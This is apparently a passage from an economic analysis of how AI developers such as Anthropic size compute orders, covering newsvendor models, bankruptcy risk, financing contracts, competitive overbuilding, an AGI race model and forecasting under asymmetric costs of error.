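With $50 of cash and a ruin cost of $300, a developer that gets 50 cents of research value from each idle unit should order about 127 units, only 16 more than it would without the research value. Under the plain rule, the same research value raised the order by 55 units.

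The risk of bankruptcy depends heavily on whether the 50 cents arrives as cash. If the developer rents its idle units to someone else for 50 cents each, an order of 196 has a failure risk of about 2 percent, compared with 18 percent when researchers use the machines. The best order is then about 173. This protection is weakest in an industry-wide slump, when resale prices collapse.

Deliberate research spending makes failure more likely for the same reason. So far the example has included only compute that the developer hopes to sell. If the developer also commits $50 to research machines, it uses up its whole cash reserve, and the chance of failing with an order of 141 goes back up to 17 percent. This matters a lot in practice because most of Anthropic's compute goes to research.

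A developer might be able to raise cash from its research by showing investors an impressive new model and selling them shares. That has worked well for the leading companies, but it depends on investors staying optimistic. They will be much less willing to buy shares in a developer whose machines sit idle for lack of demand.

### The opposite effect of limited liability

Everything so far assumes that the people who choose the order would bear its losses. But shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. If the company owes $200 and has $80, the shareholders get nothing and its lenders and suppliers lose $120. Shareholders may want a larger order when any further losses would fall on others.

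Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, worked out the consequence for companies in general. In their model, two rival firms first choose how much debt to take on and then how much to produce, before they know how good the market will be. If profits don't cover the debt, the lenders take everything. The owners therefore choose the output that is best for them in the outcomes where the firm survives. With more debt, the firm fails in more outcomes, and in the normal case those are the ones where extra output is least profitable. Extra output is more profitable on average in the remaining outcomes, so the owners produce more. Brander and Lewis compare them to a football team that takes wild chances late in a game it is losing, since it can't do worse than lose.

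They deliberately held the firm's capital fixed and studied only output, so their result doesn't directly cover an order for data centres. The condition that drives it holds in the running example, however. An extra unit of compute earns money when demand is high and is wasted when demand is low. Owners who care only about the outcomes in which the company survives should keep buying until

r(1 − F(q)) = c(1 − F((cq − K)/r)).

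The right side is the cost of the extra unit multiplied by the probability that the company survives to pay it. Because that probability is below one, compute looks cheaper to the owners than it is.

With $50 of cash and no future profits to lose, the owners would order about 150 units instead of 141. With no cash, they would order about 170. The increases are modest because the margin is high and failure is fairly rare. At $1.50 of revenue per unit, the plain rule gives an order of only 71 units, but owners with no cash would order about 122 and accept a 40 percent chance of failure. Limited liability matters most for a developer with thin margins and little money of its own.

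The owners' ability to leave losses to others changes the order very little when the developer has a valuable future. If the owners have $50 of cash and would also lose $300 if the company closed, they should order about 112 units, compared with 111 when they bear every loss in full. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last funding round, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That is about 2.1 times its obligations through 2030, and $300 is about 2.1 times the cost of 141 units. By this rough measure, Anthropic's shareholders would lose much more from failure than they could gain by leaving losses to others.

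The measure probably overstates the ruin cost, because $965 billion is what the company is worth while it is doing well. If customers stopped wanting its models, the company would lose most of its value before the bills came due, and its owners would have less reason to be careful. A developer that has fallen behind its rivals is already in this position, so its orders are a less reliable guide to what it expects from the market.

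Economists have not agreed on which effect is stronger. Brander and Lewis (1988), in *Bankruptcy Costs and the Theory of Oligopoly*, added the costs of failure to their model. When those costs are fixed, firms still increase output as their debt grows, but when they are proportional, output first falls and then rises with debt. *Product Market Competition and Optimal Debt Contracts* lets lenders who know less than the borrower design the loan, and finds that the cost of borrowing offsets the temptation, so debt makes firms compete less aggressively. Povel and Raith (2004) cite earlier models in which debt makes firms more aggressive, others in which it makes them less aggressive, and one in which it can do either.

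Lenders can see the temptation too, and can charge more, demand a guarantee, or limit what the borrower may buy. In the 1986 model, foresighted lenders pay only what the debt is worth, so on average the owners can't profit at the lenders' expense. But the temptation remains, because the owners choose their output after the loan is signed.

Suppliers may be better placed than banks to prevent this. *Inventory, Risk Shifting, and Trade Credit* shows that a shop financed by debt favours goods with high profit margins and low resale value, because the lender bears the loss if the goods don't sell. This bias is smaller when the supplier provides the credit, because the supplier sees the order before setting the terms. A chip company that helps finance its own customer has the same advantage, but it profits from bigger orders, so it has less reason to object to a large one.

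### Who loses if the order is too large

Anthropic's shareholders would lose money first, because the company would pay for unused compute out of its cash, most of which investors supplied. What happens after that depends on the contract.

If Anthropic failed, the cloud suppliers on its take-or-pay contracts would stop receiving payments but would still own the data centres. They would need other tenants, who might be scarce after a leading developer had failed.

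**Cancellable contracts.** The supplier bears more of the loss when the buyer can cancel. The 90-day exit clause in the SpaceX agreements takes effect only after an initial period. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. The terms SpaceX had filed as of June allowed either side to leave by early November 2026, but the terms in Anthropic's October filing put the earliest exits at early April and the end of May 2027. If Anthropic's demand had collapsed in December, Anthropic would have owed four to six months of payments, or roughly $12 billion to $19 billion at the full rate. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term, which suggests that SpaceX valued the right to take back its machines more than guaranteed income.

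**Conditional contracts.** Some $34.9 billion of Anthropic's agreement with the cloud firm Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on the facility. Anthropic's conditional or terminable arrangements total $213.8 billion, of which it expects to pay only $4.3 billion before October 2027. The conditions don't let Anthropic cancel if its customers leave. They might still help, because a slump that left Anthropic with too much compute would probably also stop lenders from financing data centres. But if lenders stopped while demand was still high, the same conditions would leave Anthropic short of compute. Musk claimed in October that debt markets had nearly closed to companies that depend on AI data centres, though he runs a competitor.

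Outside lenders carry part of the risk in the financing vehicle that leases Google's chips to Anthropic. Apollo, Blackstone and several banks committed the money, according to Epoch AI, and Broadcom's guarantee leaves $4.5 billion of the debt uncovered. The vehicle owns the hardware, so the borrowing doesn't appear on Anthropic's books, as Cape Fear Advisors points out in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, but Anthropic still owes the rent.

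The guarantee lets Anthropic order more chips than lenders would finance on its credit alone, because it mostly removes their reason for caution. The unguaranteed $4.5 billion is a small sign that some lenders would have accepted the risk anyway. Anthropic's shareholders still have reason to be cautious, since they lose their company if it fails.

Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to AllMind. Anthropic never has to repay the investment, so unlike a loan, it can't bankrupt the company. In the running example, it works like extra cash and raises the best order. The suppliers get some of the money back as sales, but if Anthropic fails, they lose both the investment and the customer.

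The value of a guarantee depends on the guarantor's finances. Carpinelli and colleagues expect that, if the industry builds too much capacity, profits would fall faster at companies that depend almost entirely on AI chips than at other large firms. A supplier that has invested in its customers and guaranteed their debts would then have to pay out just as its own sales fell.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, raised this concern about the financial system as a whole. It described the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Circular financing includes deals in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys from it. The Bank worried that these links make trouble in one place more likely to spread.

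The Bank of England estimated that the large cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It expected their AI-related bond issues to pass $305 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's. Much of the other financing runs through separate companies that depend on leases, purchase agreements and guarantees, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the cloud companies could meet all their obligations at once. The Bank warned that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

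Investors had already done so several times that autumn, and the Bank found limited damage to other markets. But those episodes involved share prices, and no leading developer had defaulted on its compute contracts.

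## Why competition raises the order

The ruin cost gives a developer a reason to order less compute, but a developer that orders less than its rivals may lose customers to them, and perhaps the lead in research. The calculations so far have mostly left out rivals. Including them raises the shortage cost, and therefore the best order.

### Customers who leave for good

In the running example, each unit of demand the developer can't serve costs it $2 of profit, plus any later profits it loses if the customer stays with a rival. Counting $1 of later profits per unserved unit raised the best order to about 172 units. If the later profits are instead $3 per unserved unit, or a year and a half of profit if a unit is a year's use, the shortage cost is $5 and the surplus cost is $1. Compared with counting no later profits, this raises the critical ratio from 2/3 to 5/6 and the best order from 141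 units to about 217, ignoring bankruptcy.

The larger order lowers expected profit in the current period from about $147 to about $126, but it also lowers the expected loss of future business from about $125 to about $71. The developer will have idle machines five times out of six. If it had no cash, it would also fail to cover its compute bill about a third of the time, so the ruin cost would bring the order back down.

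The $3 is a guess, and a high one if customers can come back as easily as they left. Most of Anthropic's business customers pay by use, so they can leave a developer that has run out of compute and return when it has more. Some will stay away, for example because they have rebuilt their software around a rival's model. Customers can also switch only if a rival has spare compute. In 2026, customers had booked months of future capacity across the industry, so those a developer turned away may often have had to wait at its rivals too. The extra shortage cost is highest when one developer underestimates demand and its rivals don't.

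### What more research compute buys

Running short of compute also hurts research. In Amodei's toy model, unexpectedly high demand reduced research compute from $50 billion to $30 billion. The harm depends on how strongly the pace of research responds to compute.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, the cut from $50 billion to $30 billion slows research by about 23 percent. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three labs during a period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months if each lab puts half its compute into research. If each puts in a quarter, it lasts only 22.1 months, partly because the labs' total compute keeps doubling every six months.

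By the same formula, a lab with twice as much research compute finishes in about 14.4 months. Raising research compute by a factor of 1.4, the gain Amodei thought too small to be worth the money, saves a little under two months.

A two-month difference could still decide who has the best model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal index of model capability gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4. Anthropic's public models had gained 4.8 points between August and November, so a three-point lead is roughly two months of progress. The comparison favours Anthropic, which tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. Gan's numbers also describe a hypothetical future period and aren't estimates for any actual lab.

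*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives a reason to think that compute matters less than the size of the orders suggests. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run larger than 10²⁶ operations.

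But Kaplan was describing only the final training run. Researchers also need compute for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan therefore still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 140.5. Radar Digital attributes such gains to reinforcement learning.

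Better algorithms may also help more when a developer has more compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They could only test runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new algorithms help little at small scale and much more at large scale. A developer short of compute could therefore gain less than its rivals from the same idea, whether it published the idea or copied it.

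Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping research on AI capabilities at 15 percent of compute would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Gan's formula gives a delay of about seven months for a cut from 50 to 15 percent. These two different approaches both imply that a drastic cut in research compute would delay a lab by about a year or less. That supports a larger order for a developer in a close race, but a developer two years ahead or behind would gain little from ordering more.

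### Capacity that keeps others out

A large order might also discourage rivals from building. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an established firm could deter newcomers by holding more capacity than it needed, because they would expect it to flood the market and push prices down if they entered. Avinash Dixit objected in 1980 that idle capacity deters newcomers only if the established firm would still want to use it after they arrived.

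Deterrence is still possible in Dixit's version, because money already spent on capacity no longer affects the decision to serve one more customer. A developer that owes $1 for a unit of compute whether or not it uses it will accept almost any price above the unit's running costs. A newcomer that hasn't ordered yet needs to earn at least $1 per unit, so it should stay out if it expects the price to fall below that.

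Take-or-pay contracts make the threat to newcomers believable, because the developer saves nothing by leaving the machines idle. A contract that can be cancelled on 90 days' notice protects the developer better from a surplus, since it can avoid most of the cost by giving the machines back, but it does less to keep rivals away for the same reason.

Deterrence probably doesn't work among the leading companies, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft already own enormous capacity and could make the same threat in return. It may work better against smaller developers. An early buyer can also take chips and electricity that a rival would otherwise have had. Spence and Dixit didn't need to consider this because the newcomer in their models could always buy capacity. The early buyer's advantage lasts until chipmakers and power companies catch up with demand.

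### Several developers and one pool of customers

In *The Competitive Newsboy*, Lippman and McCardle (1997) extended the newsvendor model to several competing firms by adding one rule for how customers divide among the firms and another for where customers go when a firm runs out. Their most general result is that if every unserved customer tries another firm, competition never lowers the industry's total stock.

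When a customer finds one firm sold out and buys from another, the first firm loses a sale and the second gains one, so each firm orders extra units to win such customers. Someone who owned all the firms wouldn't mind which one made the sale. Some of the extra units add nothing to the industry's total sales and only change which firm makes them.

Suppose two developers compete for the customers in the running example, and each has an even chance of having the better model when the compute arrives. All customers go to the developer with the better model until it runs out of compute, and then to the other. If both order x units, the developer with the better model sells its last unit when demand exceeds x, and the other does when demand exceeds 2x. Each should keep buying until the average probability of these two events falls to 1/3, the cost of a unit divided by its revenue. That happens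 at about 103 units each.

| Developers | Total order | Combined expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | $147 |
| 2 | 206 | $131 |
| 3 | 245 | $110 |
| Very many | 389 | $0 |

Two developers together order 46 percent more than a single owner would, even though total demand has the same distribution. Both would earn more if they could agree to cut back together, but each would then be tempted to order more.

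The result depends on the developers not knowing which of them will attract more customers. If customers always split evenly between the two, both run out at the same moment and neither can serve the other's excess customers. Each then orders half of 141, so competition does not raise the total order.

Mahajan and van Ryzin (2001), in *Inventory Competition Under Dynamic Consumer Choice*, found a similar pattern when customers choose their favourite product from whatever is still in stock. In their simulations, a unit cost $1 and sold for $2. Two equally attractive firms stocked 8.5 percent more than a single owner would have, and 20 firms stocked 44.6 percent more and earned about 27 percent less. When one of two firms was much more attractive than the other, the overstocking disappeared. A developer with a large lead thus has less reason to order extra computing power than one with close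 rivals.

These models fix the price, which is a serious omission for AI. *Newsvendor Decisions under Stochastic and Strategic Uncertainties*, a 2025 paper on newsvendors that also set prices, finds that high margins intensify price competition. Competition raises total orders only if it doesn't cut margins too much. If rivalry cut revenue in the running example from $3 a unit to $2, the two developers would together order about 141 units, the same number a single owner would order at $3.

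### Waiting, and what it costs

A developer could instead wait until it knows more about demand. If the developer in the running example could learn demand exactly and then buy the right amount at $1 a unit, it would expect a profit of about $275, compared with $147 if it orders now. Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open "option value". It is largest when the purchase is hard to reverse and demand is very uncertain.

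But while the developer waits, its rivals may take its customers. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile if the developer loses more than about 47 percent of its demand by doing so. This threshold is 23 percent if the log standard deviation of the forecast is 0.4 and 67 percent if it is 1.2. Greater uncertainty therefore makes waiting more attractive, even though it raises the best order for a developer that has to choose now.

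The price of late compute matters just as much. If a developer that waits has to pay $2 a unit, its expected profit falls to about $138, and it should order now even if it would lose no customers by waiting. In practice, a developer can order some compute early and the rest later, as Anthropic did when it bought short-term capacity at higher prices.

Economists disagree about how much a rival reduces the value of waiting (reviewed in Tan 2026, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*). In some models, firms rush to invest until being first is worth no more than being second. But Weeds (2002) found that both firms may delay investing when the technology is uncertain enough.

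### A race that ignores disaster

Tan's own model, which first appeared in December 2025, is about two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything the human mind can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and has value V, of which the second player gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D, whoever caused it. The payoffs are

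first player: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second player: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player prefers to go first when V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). The catastrophe term doesn't affect this threshold because it is the same in the payoffs for going first and second. Deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Between the two thresholds, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

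For example, suppose the cost is $100 billion, the chance of safety 80 percent, the catastrophe costs each player $1 trillion and the second player gets nothing. The players race once the prize exceeds $125 billion, but it would have to exceed $375 billion to justify the risk. If the catastrophe costs $2 trillion, the second figure rises to $625 billion and the first doesn't change. (Tan's proof that the gap widens contains a sign error, but the conclusion is right.)

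The result depends heavily on the assumption that the second player gets nothing. If it gets 40 percent of the prize in this example, both thresholds are $625 billion and the suicide region disappears. AI markets so far look more like the case where the prize is shared, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell competing models and a new release from one rarely drives the others out. Tan thinks AGI would be different because the winner could use it to dominate everyone else, though nobody can check that yet.

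A compute order also differs from the decision to deploy in Tan's model because bankruptcy falls on the developer that ordered too much, so the loss doesn't cancel out when that developer compares a larger order with a smaller one. In Tan's model, if the first player faced a private penalty of another $300 billion for failure, the players would race only once the prize exceeded $200 billion instead of $125 billion. The loss from an industry-wide slump could still cancel out, since even a developer that had ordered cautiously would find it harder to raise money, and the risk of a slump would then give it no reason to order less.

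Tan compares the payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to later work. So the model explains why fear of coming second could outweigh a shared danger, but not how long a developer should wait before ordering.

Gan estimated how strongly competition speeds up research from the share of compute that labs put into it. Gan set the strength of competition in the model so that the three labs would put half their compute into research, then found that a common rule would lengthen the period from 18 months to 69. If labs put so much compute into research for other reasons, such as overconfidence, the calculation will wrongly attribute it to competition.

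### The cloud companies as a test

Bankruptcy threatens cloud companies least, so if competition raises the cost of buying too little computing power, the effect should show most clearly in their orders.

On an earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly was higher.

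Neither remark is a forecast of demand. If Pichai thought a shortage was five times as costly as a surplus, then under the newsvendor rule Alphabet should build enough to have spare capacity five times out of six. He could have made the same remark while expecting much of the capacity to sit idle.

Both companies spent more than they had first told investors. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from their quarterly results, and the latest 2026 figures come from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026).

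| Company and year | First guidance | Latest guidance | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | $30–35 billion | $38–40 billion | $39.2 billion |
| Meta, 2025 | $60–65 billion | $70–72 billion | $72.2 billion |
| Alphabet, 2025 | about $75 billion | $91–93 billion | $91.4 billion |
| Meta, 2026 | $115–135 billion | up to $145 billion | |
| Alphabet, 2026 | $175–185 billion | up to $205 billion | |

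Alphabet gave no figure for the whole of 2024, when it spent $52.5 billion. In all three completed cases in the table, actual spending exceeded the top of the first range. The companies control their own budgets, so these aren't forecasting errors in the usual sense, but an investor could have done better by expecting the guidance to rise. The two companies faced the same boom, so the three cases are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

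By July 2026, the largest technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure, and Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, put expected spending for 2026 alone at $745 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports Bloomberg's October count of commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. It includes $1.3 trillion of future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion.

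The total is an imprecise measure of AI spending. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) points out that it includes some consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, and leaves out leases already running and existing debt. The companies also use different definitions, and Microsoft's purchase orders date from the end of June.

The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means their businesses bring in less cash than they spend on running costs and new equipment. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to be positive again in 2028. Oracle plans to have suppliers finance some equipment and customers pay in advance. Alphabet and Meta are still very profitable and can borrow, but the more they borrow, the less surplus computing power they could pay for out of their own money in the future.

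The competitive argument predicts these orders, but they would also make sense without it. A cloud company can rent out its spare machines, which lowers its surplus cost. In the running example, a developer that recovers 50 cents on each idle unit should order about 196 units even if it has no rivals, close to the 217 for a developer that fears losing customers permanently.

### Rivalry or imitation

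Some sceptics think the companies are mostly copying each other. Jim Covello, head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, argued in June 2024 that hype and fear of missing out had left the big technology companies no choice but to join an AI arms race. Zuckerberg partly agreed in an interview the following month. He said there was a meaningful chance that many companies were overbuilding, but that falling behind would be worse. According to Stanciuc, the research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off.

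The standard economic account of such herding comes from a 1990 paper by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, who argued that managers may ignore their own information and copy others' investments because being wrong alone hurts their reputations more than being wrong with everyone else. This account fits the two largest spenders, Meta and Alphabet, poorly. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and the founders do at Alphabet, so neither company's leadership has much to fear from disappointed shareholders. Hired managers at other companies may have more to fear.

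A developer could also imitate a rival because it misreads the rival's order. Suppose a developer with a median forecast of 100 units orders 217 because shortages would cost it so much. A rival with the same costs and no forecast of its own sees the order, takes 217 for the median, and orders about 470. If a third company makes the same mistake, it orders about 1,020. None of them has learned anything new about demand. The second company could have avoided the mistake by dividing the first order by 2.17, but only if it knew the first company's costs and how uncertain its forecast was.

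## Why an honest forecast can lean high or low

A developer's forecast can be misread as easily as its order, even if the developer is trying to tell the truth. In the running example, the developer believes that demand in two years has a median of 100 units and a log standard deviation of 0.8. Someone who asks how much compute its customers will want expects one number, but the developer could honestly give any of several.

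### One belief, several numbers

| What the questioner wants | Honest answer | Chance that demand is lower |
|---|---|---|
| The single most likely figure | 53 | 21% |
| A figure that demand is as likely to exceed as not | 100 | 50% |
| The average over all outcomes | 138 | 66% |
| A figure that demand will probably stay below | 196 | 80% |

A cloud company estimating total expected demand across many customers needs each customer's mean forecast, because means, unlike medians, can be added to get the expected total. A developer that loses four times as much from a missing unit as from an idle one needs the 80th percentile, 196, for its own order.

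The scoring method also affects which forecast is best. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) cites three surveys from 1995 to 2007 in which 44 to 52 percent of business respondents used percentage error, the size of the miss divided by the actual outcome. A forecast of 100 is off by 300 percent if demand is 25, but by only 75 percent if demand is 400. In the running example, a planner therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting about 53, which demand will exceed nearly four times out of five.

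Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price to show how badly a carelessly chosen score can rank forecasters. A "statistician" who knew how the simulation worked forecast the true mean every day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician came first only on squared error. The pessimist did slightly better than the statistician on average absolute error and much better on percentage error, and the optimist won when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast instead of the outcome.

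Forecasters are rarely told which number their audience wants. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who pointed out that surveys ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Forecasters can also be wrong about which number they are giving. Staff at the US Federal Reserve typically think of their growth forecasts as the most likely outcome, but *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) found that 192 of these forecasts, made between 1967 and 2015, make sense as means but not as medians or most likely values.

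### The best forecast when errors cost different amounts

Statisticians traditionally assumed that the cost of an error grows with its square and is the same in both directions, which makes the mean the best forecast. The economist Clive Granger objected in 1969 that real costs are rarely like this. He suggested adding a constant to the usual prediction to move it away from the more expensive kind of error (Granger 2001, *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, a reprint of the 1969 paper). His later *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* (Granger 1999) gives the example of a computer that is 10 percent too small for its task, which costs its owner a different amount from one that is 10 percent too big.

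In the simplest case, every unit of shortage costs the same amount and every unit of surplus costs the same amount, but the two amounts differ. The newsvendor problem has the same cost structure, so the best forecast is again the quantile at the critical ratio. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this quantile is μ + zσ, where z depends only on the critical ratio. When a unit of shortage costs four times as much as a unit of surplus, z is 0.84.

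Straight-line costs are too mild if a large shortage does disproportionate damage. The economist Hal Varian introduced an alternative in 1974, in a paper on assessing real estate. With e for the outcome minus the forecast, the cost is

exp(ae) − ae − 1.

Economists call this the linex cost because, when a is positive, it grows almost linearly with the size of the error if the forecast is too high and exponentially if it is too low. If a is 0.05, an outcome 20 units above the forecast costs about twice as much as one 20 units below it, and an outcome 60 units above costs about eight times as much as one 60 units below.

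The best forecast under this cost takes a few lines to work out. For a normally distributed outcome and a forecast f, the average of exp(ae) is exp(a(μ − f) + a²σ²/2), and the average of e is μ − f. The expected cost is therefore

exp(a(μ − f) + a²σ²/2) − a(μ − f) − 1.

Its slope with respect to f is a − a·exp(a(μ − f) + a²σ²/2), which is zero when the exponent is zero. That gives

f = μ + (a/2)σ².

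The forecaster should add *a*/2 times the variance to the mean. If overestimates do more damage than underestimates, *a* is negative and the forecast should be below the mean.

In the running example, the linex cost works on the logarithm of demand but not on demand itself, because very large demand is likely enough to make the expected cost infinite whatever the forecast. The logarithm follows a bell curve with a variance of 0.64, so setting a to 1 gives a forecast of 138, the same as mean demand, and setting a to 2 gives about 190.

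### Why the lean grows with uncertainty

Granger's constant adjustment is best only if the forecaster is always equally uncertain. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction under Asymmetric Loss*, dropped that assumption and found that the best adjustment changes with uncertainty, in proportion to the standard deviation under straight-line costs and to the variance under linex costs. The table shows both adjustments for a forecast with a mean of 100.

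| Standard deviation | Best forecast, shortage four times as costly as surplus | Best forecast, linex with a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 102.5 |
| 20 | 117 | 110 |
| 40 | 134 | 140 |

A fixed adjustment can be worse than none. Under this linex cost, adding 10 to the mean is the right adjustment when the standard deviation is 20. If the standard deviation falls to 10, a forecaster who still adds 10 has an expected cost about 40 percent higher than one who reports the mean. If it rises to 40, reporting the mean has more than three times the expected cost of the best forecast.

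Outsiders can check whether unequal costs explain why a developer's forecasts are too high. If they do, the forecasts should be further off for distant years than for the next quarter.

The check isn't conclusive, because a forecaster who overestimates the growth rate will also miss by more in distant years. It helps to count how often the outcome falls below the forecast, as well as by how much. Under straight-line costs, a forecaster with a ratio of 0.8 should be too high 80 percent of the time at every horizon. One who overestimates the growth rate will be too high only slightly more often than too low for the next quarter, but almost always too high several years out. The two are harder to tell apart under linex costs, because the share of forecasts that are too high also rises with uncertainty, from 60 percent in the first row of the table to 84 percent in the last.

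### Working out the costs from past errors

The same counting can be used in reverse to estimate a forecaster's costs. If outcomes were below the forecast 80 times out of 100, and costs rise in proportion to the size of the miss, the forecaster acted as if each unit of shortage cost four times as much as each unit of surplus. The estimate needs many forecasts, because with only 20, a forecaster who aims for the median will quite often be too high in 12 or more.

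Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) turned this into a general method in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*. The method estimates the costs and tests whether the forecaster used the available information well. Suppose a forecaster is too high 80 percent of the time overall, but 95 percent after a strong quarter and 65 percent after a weak one. No single cost ratio can explain both figures, so the forecaster must be misusing the news from the previous quarter. If the two figures were about the same, unequal costs alone would explain why the forecasts lean high.

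*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) applied a method that allows for unequal costs of error to a long-running survey of American professional forecasters. The data covered 108 people who had each predicted US output growth, before adjusting for inflation, for at least 20 quarters. Growth was higher than predicted by an average of 0.6 percentage points a year, and 90 of the 108 forecasters predicted too low on average. Assuming that errors in both directions cost the same, the test rejected rationality for between 19 and 56 forecasters, depending on which past information it included. About five would fail by chance. After allowing for unequal costs, the number fell to seven and five for two of the sets of information, and was close to the chance level for most of the others.

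The errors could be explained by costs that were only moderately unequal. In most estimates, predicting too much growth cost between one and just over two times as much as predicting too little. In a second survey, which recorded where people worked, Elliott and colleagues could reject the combination of rationality and equal costs for six of 15 forecasters at banks, one of 12 in industry and none of six academics. An academic probably loses about the same from either mistake, while a bank may lose more from an unexpected slump. The groups are far too small to settle whether this explains the difference.

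Past errors can't show that unequal costs are why a forecast leans high or low. An irrational forecaster can pass the usual tests if their bias cancels the adjustment their costs call for, and Elliott and colleagues calculated that biases as large as 3.5 standard errors could stay hidden this way. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, argue that errors can reveal which quantile someone reports but not the costs behind it, because many different cost functions have the same best forecast. They found that the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts were at about the 59 percent quantile, and higher when the staff expected strong growth. This may be consistent with the finding that these forecasts are means, because the mean of a lopsided distribution can be at its 59 percent quantile. Grolmusz (2023), in a doctoral thesis on forecasting,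 also describes a serious problem with identifying a single value for the cost ratio using the 2005 method.

All of these methods are hard to apply to AI developers, who have published few forecasts of the same quantity and whose costs have probably changed as they have grown.

### A capacity plan and a revenue promise

A developer may need to give two forecasts of the same demand on the same day, one to the team that orders compute and one to its investors. Suppose that running short of compute costs four times as much as having the same amount idle, and that falling short of a promise to investors costs four times as much as beating it by the same amount. The developer should then give the team the 80 percent quantile of demand, 196 units, and investors the 20 percent quantile, 51 units.

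At $3 of revenue per unit, the developer will promise $153 of revenue and order enough compute to earn $588. Both numbers come from the same belief, and both are honest if the developer says what each is for, although someone who saw both might suspect a lie. Matching forecasts would be more suspicious, because they would mean the developer had ignored the costs of error in at least one of them.

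Dario Amodei has publicly named a quantile, which is unusual. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*, he said Anthropic wanted to buy an amount of compute it could pay for "even in the 10th percentile" scenario. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) dates the remark to an interview at the New York Times DealBook Summit on 3 December 2025.

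Planning for very low demand in this way needn't lead to a small order. In the running example, the 10 percent quantile of demand is 36 units, which would bring in about $108. A developer with no cash could therefore order 108 units, more than its median forecast, and still pay for them in that scenario. If each unit earned only $2, it could order only 72. The example supports Amodei's statement in the same interview, reported in Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, that the size of the buffer was "basically determined by my margins".

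Cash matters in the same way. With $100 in the bank, the developer could order 208 units and pass the same test. Amodei said that some companies' assumptions were "very far inflected on the optimistic". He refused to name anyone, though the conversation had just turned to OpenAI's spending. He may be right, but a larger order doesn't prove that a rival's assumptions are optimistic, because the rival may have more cash or better margins.

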